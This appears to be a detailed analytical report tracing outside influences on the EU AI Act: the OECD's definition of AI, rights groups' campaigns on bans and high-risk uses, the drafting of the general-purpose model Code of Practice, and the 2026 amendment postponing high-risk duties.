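The phrase "adaptiveness after deployment" is the strongest evidence that the Act borrowed from the OECD. It is the only main addition with no precedent in the EU drafts, and the same three words would be very unlikely to appear in the final law if the negotiators had not used the OECD text. But the phrase has almost no legal effect. Under the Act, a system "may exhibit" adaptiveness, so one that never changes after release can still be an AI system.

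### Whether the OECD revised its text for the EU

The OECD had the EU in mind when it revised the definition. *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained* gives technical reasons for each change and a strategic reason for the update, which was to bring the definition into line with regulation elsewhere, "including in the European Union and Japan". OECD countries were already working on a five-year review of the organisation's AI principles, due in 2024, but they agreed to update the definition "urgently", before finishing the review.

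The post carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the OECD's official views, but the timing supports its account. IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) cites a Euractiv report from that week that the new text would inform the AI Act. According to the unsigned IAPP article, negotiators had put off discussing the definition until the OECD finished, and EU policymakers had seen the revised text by mid-October.

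The OECD's status as an outsider is also questionable. In 2023, 22 of the EU's 27 governments were members, and the Commission takes part in the organisation's work. The same governments could therefore discuss the definition at both the OECD and the EU Council. Some of the OECD's apparent influence on the EU was European governments agreeing on a text with the United States, Japan and others before using it in the EU.

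### Who wanted the OECD's definition

Parliament adopted the OECD's approach at the request of several of its political groups and "a number of sectoral organisations", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act MEPs fine tune their position ahead of a vote*. The US government had also recommended the spirit of the OECD definition in its non-paper of October 2022. Parliament explained in a recital that alignment with international organisations would bring "legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance". *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task* (Egleston and Twiggs, 2024) points out that the final Act has a similar recital. This is unusually good evidence of outside influence, because lawmakers rarely name such an influence in the law itself.

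Many companies had asked for a narrower definition. In the 2021 consultation, Intel, IBM and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE complained that the Commission's definition covered too much. ITIF's *AI Act Should Be Tech Neutral to Avoid Slowing Innovation* (2023) proposed covering only machine learning whose parameters are "unknown to the provider or user". In Parliament, the legal affairs committee's draft opinion of March 2022 would have limited the definition to machine learning and optimisation methods. Parliament chose a broader definition than either proposal.

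The governments also wanted a narrower text. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act Institutions Debate Definition of AI* (2023), they feared that the Act would cover traditional software, so the Council named particular techniques. The OECD's revision gave Parliament a definition with no list of techniques and gave the Council back the word "infers", which it had used to separate AI from ordinary programs. The Council's techniques remain in a recital, as approaches that make inference possible.

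If the OECD had not revised its definition in November 2023, the negotiators would probably have combined the Council's and Parliament's texts into a very similar definition that left out adaptiveness. The OECD's 2019 definition had more influence. The Commission started from it, and two years later it gave Parliament a respectable alternative to a list of techniques.

### Stuart Russell and implicit objectives

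The phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" is the part of the definition that AI safety researchers can best claim to have influenced. Under the Commission's wording, a company might have argued that its system was not AI because no human had defined the system's goals. The OECD's explanation gives the example of ChatGPT, whose developers do not program its objectives directly. The model acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly through training on human feedback.

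Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, wrote that explanation. *Defining AI Systems* (Karathanasis, 2023) describes him as the person behind the new definition. The center had discussed implicit objectives in its response to the Commission's 2021 consultation. Trincado Castán repeats the center's example of a self-driving car, whose explicit objective is to get from A to B and whose implicit objectives include not killing pedestrians on the way.

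According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Progress Report* (2023), Russell had "multiple calls" about the Act with members of Parliament and Commission negotiators in the year to May 2023, and was also in contact with the OECD. Parliament's draft of March 2023, the first known EU text with the phrase, falls within that year. In the report, the center claims credit for a different change, on recommender systems.

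Russell probably had some influence on the phrase, since he raised the subject early and then dealt with both organisations that adopted it. But he was one of many experts advising the OECD, and no public record identifies who put the words into Parliament's draft. His older textbook with Peter Norvig may also have had some influence, since *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces most legal definitions of AI back to the OECD and to that book.

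According to Trincado Castán, the philosopher Luciano Floridi called the phrase a mistake because it invites science-fiction scenarios in which an AI has objectives of its own. The car example is a reasonable answer, since a goal can be implicit in a design without the machine wanting anything.

### The G7 code and the Council of Europe convention

The evidence that two other international texts influenced the Act is weaker. One is the voluntary code of October 2023 from the G7, a group of seven large democracies whose meetings the EU also attends. The G7 drew it up in the Hiroshima process, talks named after the site of its summit that May. Article 56 of the Act instructs the AI Office to encourage codes of practice, "taking into account international approaches".

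The drafters named no document, but the G7 code is the most obvious candidate for the approach they meant. The code asks developers to assess risks, watch for incidents and secure their models, much as the Act's systemic risk tier does. But Parliament had already proposed most of these duties in June, and the Commission had helped negotiate the code. The evidence that the code influenced the Act's wording is therefore weak.

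The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, was negotiating a treaty on AI while the EU worked on the Act. The treaty's draft of 18 December 2023 defined AI in the same words as the OECD. That draft appeared ten days after the political agreement on the Act, so it fails the hoop test as a source for the Act. The OECD text explains why the treaty and the Act have similar definitions, which a researcher who compared only those two might attribute to one influencing the other.

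The Commission negotiated the treaty on the EU's behalf and had good reason to keep it compatible with a law the EU was about to adopt. The Act is therefore more likely to have influenced the treaty than the reverse. Earlier drafts of the treaty circulated during 2023 and could have affected the Act in other ways, but the shared definition is not evidence that they did.

### Is the definition too broad?

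Critics of the 2021 proposal objected most to the third group in Annex I. Almost any program uses some statistics, search or optimisation, so the list could have brought ordinary software under the Act. Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, wrote that the Slovenian text had narrowed the definition in response to this kind of criticism. The Council's later general approach removed the third group from the definition, but this narrowing was partly cosmetic because new recitals put Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation back under the two remaining headings.

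Others wanted a broad definition. They argued that a program's risks depend on what people use it for, and that a closed list of techniques would encourage developers to switch to one that was not listed. Some even suggested calling the law a "Software Act".

The final definition relies mainly on the word "infers" to separate AI from other software, and the boundary is still unclear. Trincado Castán thinks the statistics package SPSS would fall outside the Act, because it only processes data according to programmed rules. But SPSS can fit a logistic regression, which derives its parameters from data. The Council's 2022 recitals listed logistic regression as an AI technique.

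The Commission published guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply. National Law Review's *Understanding the Scope of “Artificial Intelligence (AI) System” Definition* (2025) notes that they are not binding. The guidelines exclude some software, including basic data processing and programs based on classical heuristics (simple rules of thumb). The law firm Linklaters complained in *EU – Guidance On “AI systems”* that they "leave plenty of grey and ask more questions than they answer".

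Linklaters also doubts that this matters much in practice, because most of the Act's duties apply only to a few kinds of use, and the technology sophisticated enough for those uses will often clearly be AI. That is probably right for face recognition or a large language model, but it is less convincing for hiring, where an employer can reject applicants with a scoring formula written by hand. Such a formula probably falls outside the definition, though it can treat an applicant as unfairly as a trained model can.

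## What rights organisations won and lost on bans and high-risk uses

Rights organisations campaigned mainly about which uses of AI the Act should ban or treat as high-risk. The fullest list of their demands is *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a 30 November 2021 document by 114 civil society organisations. European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and eight other groups drafted it.

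### The demands and the result

Two assessments from April 2024 compare the Act with what campaigners asked for. Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) is a joint scorecard by people from nine organisations, several of which drafted the 2021 demands. *Packed with Loopholes* (Day, Iwańska and colleagues, 2024) gives the view of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and two other groups.

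| Demand of November 2021 | The Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the social-scoring ban to private companies | Ban covers public and private bodies | Met |
| Ban live facial recognition in public places | Ban on police use, with exceptions | Partly met |
| Ban emotion recognition | Ban in workplaces and education only | Partly met |
| Ban police use of AI to predict crime | Ban on predictions about individuals based solely on profiling | Partly met |
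| Ban biometric sorting of people by protected characteristics | Ban with an exception for police | Partly met |
| Require an impact assessment before every high-risk use | Duty mainly for public bodies | Partly met |
| List every high-risk use in a public database | Public authorities only, with police and migration entries kept secret | Partly met |
| Give people rights to explanation and redress | Complaints and explanations, but organisations can rarely complain for others | Partly met |
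| Make all AI accessible to people with disabilities | High-risk systems only | Partly met |
| Require public reporting of all AI's resource use and emissions | Energy documentation for general-purpose models | Partly met |
| Ban facial recognition on recorded footage | High-risk use, no ban | Refused |
| Ban profiling of migrants that restricts asylum | No ban | Refused |
| Protect people outside the EU from European AI | No such duty | Refused |

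Lawmakers met only one of these demands in full, extending the social-scoring ban to private companies. The statement cannot have prompted this change, because Slovenia, which held the Council presidency, had included it in a compromise text circulated a day earlier. Coalition members had been campaigning for wider bans since before the Commission's proposal, so they may have influenced Slovenian officials in some other way.

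Both assessments conclude that the Act fails to protect rights properly, but they measure it against what campaigners wanted. The Act is stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal on most of the points in the table. It is weaker on two others, because it exempts national security and lets providers decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk.

### Four provisions through the drafts

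*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2024), the preprint of the process-tracing study, identifies the trilogue as the turning point for fundamental rights. Parliament increased protection overall, but the Council had the most influence on policing, migration and national security. Palmiotto attributes this to governments' reluctance to give the EU authority over those subjects. Four provisions show how much protection changed between versions.

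| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public | Ban for police, with exceptions | Wider exceptions | Full ban | Ban for police, with narrower exceptions |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk for police and borders | High-risk for police and borders | Ban in policing, borders, work and education | Ban in work and education, high-risk elsewhere |
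| Rights impact assessment | None | None | Users of high-risk systems | Public bodies and some private ones |
| Systems on the high-risk list | Always high-risk | Exempt if their output is "purely accessory" | Exempt if no significant risk, after notice to an authority | Exempt if the provider finds that a condition applies |

### Live facial recognition

The Commission wanted to let police use live facial recognition to find crime victims, prevent imminent threats and track down suspects in 32 types of crime. The coalition wanted a ban with no exceptions that also covered private users and recorded footage. The Council instead widened the exceptions, for example to cover threats to critical infrastructure.

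Parliament adopted a full ban on live use, but it had been leaning that way before the coalition published its demands. In an October 2021 resolution, it called for a ban on police use of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places. The coalition was therefore lobbying a majority that largely agreed with it, which makes its contribution hard to measure.

Seven weeks before the deal, the Spanish presidency outlined the eventual compromise in a Council of the European Union note of 17 October 2023. It proposed to keep the exceptions but narrow them, cut the list of crimes from 32 to 16, and require a judge's decision. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) reports that France, Italy, Hungary and four other countries wanted a longer list when the governments' ambassadors discussed it in late November.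 The text the Council put forward during the December talks, published in *The Member States’ Wish List* (Henning), listed 19 crimes, but the final Act lists 16.

After the deal, a policy adviser at EDRi said the EU had taken steps to legalise live facial recognition in public. The Act does not itself authorise any police force to use it, because each country must first pass its own law. Day and colleagues make the more precise objection that governments might now cite the Act to justify laws permitting particular uses of face recognition that some national authorities had prohibited under data protection law.

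Police have more freedom with recorded footage. They need authorisation to search it for a known suspect, but the crime does not have to be serious.

### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition software is supposed to infer people's feelings from their faces, voices or other physical signs, though many researchers doubt that it works. The coalition asked for a complete ban, but Parliament voted to ban it only in policing, border control, workplaces and education.

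In October 2023 the Spanish presidency offered governments two ways to narrow Parliament's ban. They could keep it in all four settings but limit it to specific uses, or apply it only in workplaces and education. By 24 November the presidency had chosen the second option, which became law with an exception for medical and safety reasons.

Five days later, Denmark's ambassador said that any ban "must be proportionate" and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination, Maggiore and colleagues report. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took similar positions. These remarks came too late to explain the narrower ban, although the same governments had probably expressed their views during the earlier consultations.

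The ban protects employees and students but not customers, so Maggiore and colleagues are wrong to list shops' analysis of customers' buying intentions among the banned uses.

### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

The coalition wanted anyone planning to use a high-risk system to first assess its effects on fundamental rights. It argued that a developer cannot foresee every effect, because much of the harm depends on where and on whom a system is used. The Commission's proposal and the Council's general approach did not require this assessment. Parliament added the requirement in June 2023.

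In a Council of the European Union note of 24 November 2023, the Spanish presidency told the other governments that some form of assessment was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with Parliament. It proposed a "light version" with three main limits:

- Only public bodies and private providers of services of general interest would have to do it.
- They would not repeat work already required by data protection law.
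- Public bodies could notify a national authority of the result instead of holding a six-week consultation.

Article 27 of the final Act largely follows this outline. It also covers companies that use AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance. Day and colleagues object that users must list the risks and say what they will do if harm occurs, but have no clear duty to decide whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them. Affected people have no right to be consulted.

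This is the coalition's best claim to have changed the Act. It asked for this duty a year and a half before Parliament acted, and Parliament put it on the same people, the users of high-risk systems. *Packed with Loopholes* and the joint scorecard both contain the sentence "We successfully convinced EU institutions of the need" for these assessments. Karolina Iwańska of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law contributed to both, so they count as one self-report. AlgorithmWatch also credits campaigners, but it helped draft the original demands.

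The coalition probably did much to put fundamental-rights impact assessments back on the agenda, though it did not influence the details settled in trilogue. The Commission's expert group had recommended the assessments in its 2019 ethics guidelines, but the Commission left them out of its proposal. Parliament could therefore have found the idea without the coalition, and *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) describes the duty as Parliament's achievement against a Commission proposal that did too little for rights.

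### Who decides that a system is high-risk

Under the 2021 proposal, a system on the high-risk list was always high-risk. Both Parliament and the Council had moved away from this before the trilogue. Parliament's version required a provider that thought its system posed no significant risk to notify a national authority, which had three months to object.

The Spanish presidency combined the two positions in September 2023 and dropped the check before sale. According to another note from the Council of the European Union, the provider would assess its own system against three conditions, one of which was that the system performed only "a narrow procedural task of low complexity". The provider would have to document its reasoning and register the system. Authorities could check systems later and fine a provider that had misclassified one to avoid its duties. Any system that profiled people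 would remain high-risk.

According to the same note, Parliament surprisingly wanted to change the conditions to give providers more flexibility. Article 6(3) of the final Act has four conditions instead of three and omits the words "of low complexity". Parliament's own legal service had criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies" in an internal document that Maggiore and colleagues obtained.

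The joint scorecard attributes the rule to "heavy industry lobbying". Companies did want something like it, but some governments were complaining about the list before OpenAI asked for a narrower one in September 2022. Day and colleagues describe the rule as a loophole created in the trilogue, but both institutions had already accepted the exemption, and negotiators removed its strongest safeguard.

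### What governments did for police and security services

Maggiore and colleagues used more than 100 documents from meetings of the governments' ambassadors and interviews with participants in the negotiations. The minutes are much better evidence than the usual press accounts because they record what each government asked for while the text could still change. But the ambassadors were lawmakers themselves, so the minutes do not show whether police forces or technology suppliers had persuaded their ministries.

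France pushed hardest to exclude national security from the Act. On 18 November 2022 its representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments, including Italy, Sweden and Hungary, later backed the French position. The Council included the exclusion in its general approach in December 2022, so Day and colleagues are mistaken in saying that it appeared in the final stages of the trilogue.

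Its wording did change late, however. The Council's text in the December talks excluded systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, but on national security it only preserved governments' powers. The final Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, even when a private company operates them. Campaigners fear that a government could use this exclusion to introduce mass surveillance that the Act otherwise bans. The word "exclusively" offers some protection, since the Act still covers a camera network that police also use for ordinary crime. But the Act provides no procedure for checking a government's claim that a system is used only for national security.

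Biometric categorisation sorts people by traits such as religion or political opinion. In a document dated 24 November 2023, France argued that police needed it to search for violent extremists by the badges or accessories they wore. The Spanish presidency had already proposed an exception for police on 17 October, so the French document was not the source of the exception. Henning's early report suggested that Parliament had won on this point, but the final Act has a police exception. Either the first accounts of the deal were wrong or officials changed the terms while finishing the text.

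Spain, which was negotiating for all the EU governments in late 2023, had its own interest in predictive policing. Spain and the Netherlands were the only EU countries that admitted to using such systems. In October, Spain's ambassador defended the technology as "an important tool", and a month later Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland opposed a complete ban. The final ban does not cover predictions about places or systems that support a police officer's own assessment.

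Migration authorities gained most from the exceptions. The Act contains no ban aimed at border control, and existing EU migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply, although the coalition had wanted them covered from the start. The deadline is still better for the coalition than the Commission's proposal, which would have exempted the databases until lawmakers changed the rules governing them.

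### What the negotiators traded

The Spanish presidency described its October proposal as a package. Parliament would give up some of its new bans, those uses would become high-risk instead, and governments would accept more safeguards. In November the presidency added the impact assessment to the package, calling it "closely linked" to the bans and the police exceptions. The presidency's own description is unusually direct evidence of a trade. The self-classification rule was not part of that trade, because negotiators had already agreed on the mechanism on 24 October.

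Governments gave way most easily on Parliament's proposal to ban scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. National officials signalled that they were open to the ban, which was not on the coalition's 2021 list. Unlike live facial recognition, such scraping was done mainly by private companies.

Eunews (2023) reported that on 7 December, after 22 hours of talks, Parliament's team was under pressure to accept almost all of the Council's position on police uses. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that the discussion of bans had begun only at six in the morning, when everyone was exhausted.

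Parliament's side was also divided. Henning, citing Euractiv, reports that the liberal co-rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache supported the Council's demands at least for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain. Brando Benifei, the other co-rapporteur and also a Social Democrat, resisted, and Parliament's team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands. Agence Europe judged that the Council was in the stronger position on the final day of talks, which dealt with bans and national security.

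### The argument from proportionality

Governments argued that complete bans would deprive police of useful tools in serious cases, and that strict conditions could prevent abuse. The final rules on live facial recognition are a reasonable attempt to set such conditions. They limit the purposes and crimes for which police can use it, and an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The rules will not satisfy campaigners who think any such system ends anonymity in public, because the cameras still have to scan everyone to find one person.

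The argument works less well for emotion recognition. If the software cannot reliably read emotions, police gain little from it to outweigh the harm to a person it wrongly marks as deceptive. The argument works worst for national security, because the Act excludes national security systems and so does not weigh their benefits against their effect on rights. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou of the University of Amsterdam told Maggiore and colleagues that EU court rulings of 2020 and 2022 required governments to justify such exceptions and interpret them narrowly. Governments can answer that the EU treaties leave national security to them.

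Companies had a good case for some kind of filter on the high-risk list. A tool that only drafts job descriptions, OpenAI's example, makes no decisions about applicants, so treating it like software that rejects them would create paperwork with little benefit. The profiling rule also prevents the most obvious abuse, since a program that ranks candidates by their personal characteristics cannot be exempted through the filter.

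But none of this is a reason for the provider to make the decision alone. Day and colleagues worry about systems that merely "prepare" a decision but still influence it, and about authorities with too few staff to check. Parliament's notification procedure would have dealt with part of the problem, but it would also have given those same authorities more work. How well the final rule works is still unknown, because the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties before they took effect.

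### Why Parliament was easier to persuade

Day and colleagues blame unequal access. They write that rights groups had little chance to contribute, particularly in the Council and the trilogue, while companies, police and security services had great influence. The Council's secrecy supports the claim about rights groups. An outsider can find out which member of Parliament opposes an amendment and ask for a meeting, but may never learn which government in the Council asked for an exception.

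Access alone cannot explain the outcome. Civil society groups had about a tenth of the meetings on AI that members of Parliament listed for 2023, far fewer than companies had, but still got much of what they wanted into Parliament's text. Some members already shared their aims and mainly needed arguments and wording.

Governments accepted a ban on employers and schools using emotion recognition, but refused one for police and border guards. Palmiotto's explanation, that governments resisted limits on their own powers, fits this difference better than poor access does. The technology, the campaigners and the negotiators were the same in all four settings, so if poor access had been the main obstacle, the campaigners should have done about equally badly in each.

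The coalition addressed its 2021 demands to national governments as well as to Parliament, and 16 organisations appealed to the Council again in EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023), published on 29 November. By then the Council presidency had finished consulting national officials and had sent the ambassadors its proposals on bans and police exceptions. An earlier appeal would have had a better chance of affecting those proposals, but probably only if it had won over the interior ministries that wanted to use the technology.

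## How outsiders changed the rules after adoption

The articles of the 2024 Act do not list the risks that developers in the systemic risk tier must reduce or define an adequate evaluation. Lawmakers left those details to the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote between September 2024 and July 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act itself. Outsiders tried to influence both texts, and some of them helped write the Code.

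### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the Code, and about 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The experts led four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known researchers warning of catastrophic risks from AI, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung, lead author of "Frontier AI Regulation", was a vice-chair of the group on developers' internal risk management. Rishi Bommasani, lead author of the Stanford paper that gave Parliament the term "foundation model", was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. The thirteen also included law professors and a former member of Parliament, Marietje Schaake.

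Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is limited to the systemic risk tier.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They were supposed to finish by 2 May, but the Commission published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

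### Separate meetings for model developers

At the end of April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. It reports that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Fifteen US companies were on the reported guest list, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and insiders said they never received the promised minutes.

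These organisations took part in larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. They could not unmute themselves, and one participant said they could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

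The Commission denied any "structural favouring". Its spokesperson told Kroet that all participants could engage "through the same channels", which is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend. A better defence would have been that the Act itself gives developers and civil society different roles. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite developers to help draw up a code, while civil society may "support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement was a possible compromise, since the Commission had included civil society without being required to.

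In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but a developer in a small workshop had a much better chance of getting an answer.

The investigators also questioned the role of three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, had received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Insiders said the consultancies summarised or reviewed written comments for the drafters. A conflict of interest could therefore have affected the text, but the investigation gives no example of this. In June the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudswoman, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

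Access to drafts of the Code of Practice seems to have become more unequal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that a few leading US companies had seen the latest version while other participants had not. Paul Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission, which makes the claim more credible. Unequal access also means that the least is known about the last round of changes, as with the trilogue on the Act.

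### Three drafts and a final text

The table compares four disputed provisions. The last column lists requests from Google and Microsoft papers that the investigators obtained, and from *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register.

| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 | Industry request |
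|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the mandatory list of systemic risks | On the optional list | Not one of four named risks | Make it optional |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Required | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions | Do not make it mandatory |
| Training data obtained from others | Check it for copyright problems | "Reasonable efforts" to get information | No specific duty | "Reasonable efforts" |
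| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use | Narrower copyright duties in general |

Google and Microsoft asked for the same change on discrimination in identical words, and the next draft made it. The investigators treat this as a lobbying success. The shared wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but it doesn't show why the drafters agreed. The drafters also had a legal reason to make the change, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too.

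The law did not require the drafters to take discrimination off the mandatory list, though. One of its recitals lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that general-purpose models can create, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The drafters had also kept discrimination on the mandatory list in two drafts, presumably working from the same definition. Lobbying therefore probably contributed to the change.

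Eight current and former members of Parliament told the Commission of their "great concern" about the third draft, and civil society groups also objected. The final Code moved slightly in their direction. Every signatory must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide which ones their model poses.

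Industry mostly lost the dispute over outside evaluation. The final Code requires both qualified outsiders and the developer's own staff to evaluate a model in the top tier. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could become a large loophole if few organisations can do the work.

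Negotiators had dropped Parliament's similar requirement in late 2023, and a recital in the final Act allows either internal or external testing. The industry paper's complaint that the Code revived ideas lawmakers had "debated and rejected" therefore had some basis. Supporters of the Code can answer that it is voluntary and that developers may prove compliance in another way.

**Copyright.** The industry paper discusses the second draft as the current one, so it must have been written before March 2025. It asked for "reasonable efforts" to be enough for checking datasets, and the third draft used that phrase for the same duty. This match is closer than the one on discrimination because the request and the change share both wording and subject. But lawyers use "reasonable efforts" all the time, so the match is far from proof that the paper caused the change.

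The investigation came out before the final Code, so it does not cover the changes made after the third draft. The final Code dropped the duty to ask about other people's datasets, a better result for companies than the request in the paper, but it made the rule on infringing output stricter again.

### Safety researchers as drafters

Several of the people who wrote the Code had spent years arguing for duties on the most capable models. They influenced the safety chapter more directly than a position paper could, but they had to satisfy the Commission, stay close to the Act and produce something companies would sign. An unnamed civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures.

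All four risks on the list have a basis in the Act's recitals, but the drafters chose which of the recitals' many examples to make mandatory. Three of the four are standard concerns of safety researchers. Discrimination and privacy, which matter more to rights organisations, are not on the list, and a group of thirteen civil rights lawyers would probably have chosen different risks.

The safety chapter also built on promises companies had already made. It requires each developer in the top tier to write a framework stating how it will measure risks and what it will do as those risks grow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks by 2024, so this central requirement was easy for them to accept.

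The requirement for outside evaluation is the best evidence that the choice of authors mattered. Governments had kept it out of the law and industry opposed it, so officials seem unlikely to have put it back on their own. The dispute over copyright may also have helped it survive. A person at an AI governance nonprofit said industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Companies facing copyright lawsuits had more to lose on that issue and may have spent less effort on the safety chapter.

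### Who signed

The companies' main leverage was the threat not to sign the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's chief lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would stay out unless the Code changed significantly. Nemitz and Oueslati describe this as an outright refusal, made in February, months before there was a final text. Google also cast doubt on its participation. Soon afterwards Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes a similar official description of the final Code, as helping developers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

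In an April 2025 letter to the Commission, the US mission to the EU objected to the Code and, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the investigators, pushed for a pause in applying the Act.

A day after the Code of Practice was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had still not said whether they would sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral later signed the whole Code. Meta declined, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach.

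Meta did not sign any of the Code, even though the drafters had weakened the copyright chapter. If they made these concessions to win Meta's signature, they failed, but the concessions may have secured Google's. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, still called the final text a "disproportionate burden". Lobby groups have reasons to say this whatever the outcome, so the signatures are better evidence of what the companies were willing to accept.

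### The timetable of the 2026 amendment

The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. EU governments agreed their position on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March, and the first trilogue took place the same day.

By mid-April the negotiators had settled most of the text. Five disputes remained, according to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a 17 April note to the governments' ambassadors. The final column is based on the published law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

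| Dispute | Parliament | Council | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws | Take all of them out of the Act's direct rules | Keep them in, but remove duplication | Machinery out, the others in |
| Sexual images of real people and child abuse images | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Supervising a developer's product built on its own model | AI Office, with national authorities able to step in | AI Office only | AI Office only, with exceptions |
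| Marking the output of existing generative systems | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
| National test environments for new AI systems | Earlier than the Council's date | By 2 December 2027 | By 2 August 2027 |

The second trilogue, on 28 April, ended without a deal. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to the dispute over products. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk duties would have applied.

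The 2 August date affected the bargaining because, if the talks had failed, companies and authorities would have faced the high-risk duties that day without the standards they were waiting for. In its note, the Council stressed that governments wanted a quick agreement for this reason, so Parliament could expect some concession in return for agreeing quickly.

### Why the high-risk duties moved

The amendment postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and policing by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, with the same two dates as final deadlines. The negotiators dropped that condition and made the two dates fixed start dates.

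The official reason, given in the law's second recital, is that European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and governments were late in setting up authorities. Independent evidence supports the second point. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a briefing by Parliament's research service which found that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for enforcement by March 2026, although the deadline had been August 2025.

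In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had also asked in an open letter for a two-year pause in the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems only.

Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had written a report on European competitiveness for the Commission. In a speech in September 2025, he said that the next stage of the Act, on high-risk systems, should wait until its drawbacks were better understood. Two months later, the Commission proposed almost exactly that. Draghi had a standing with the Commission that no company had, and the Council's note cites his report as one of the reasons for the whole simplification programme.

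The lack of standards alone could have caused a delay, because few governments wanted to enforce duties that companies did not know how to meet. Lobbying probably made the delay longer and easier to propose.

### The exemption for machinery

Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Commission has to write similar requirements into the rules for each sector. Parliament wanted to move everything in Section A to Section B. The Council presidency, then held by Cyprus, reported that no government supported this "radical change".

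The German government and German manufacturers had campaigned to loosen the Act's rules on industrial AI. In its note of 17 April, the presidency offered the ambassadors four packages. Only the last, Option D, included moving some product laws to Section B, with machinery as the example. The negotiators agreed on a version of it three weeks later, after the failed trilogue.

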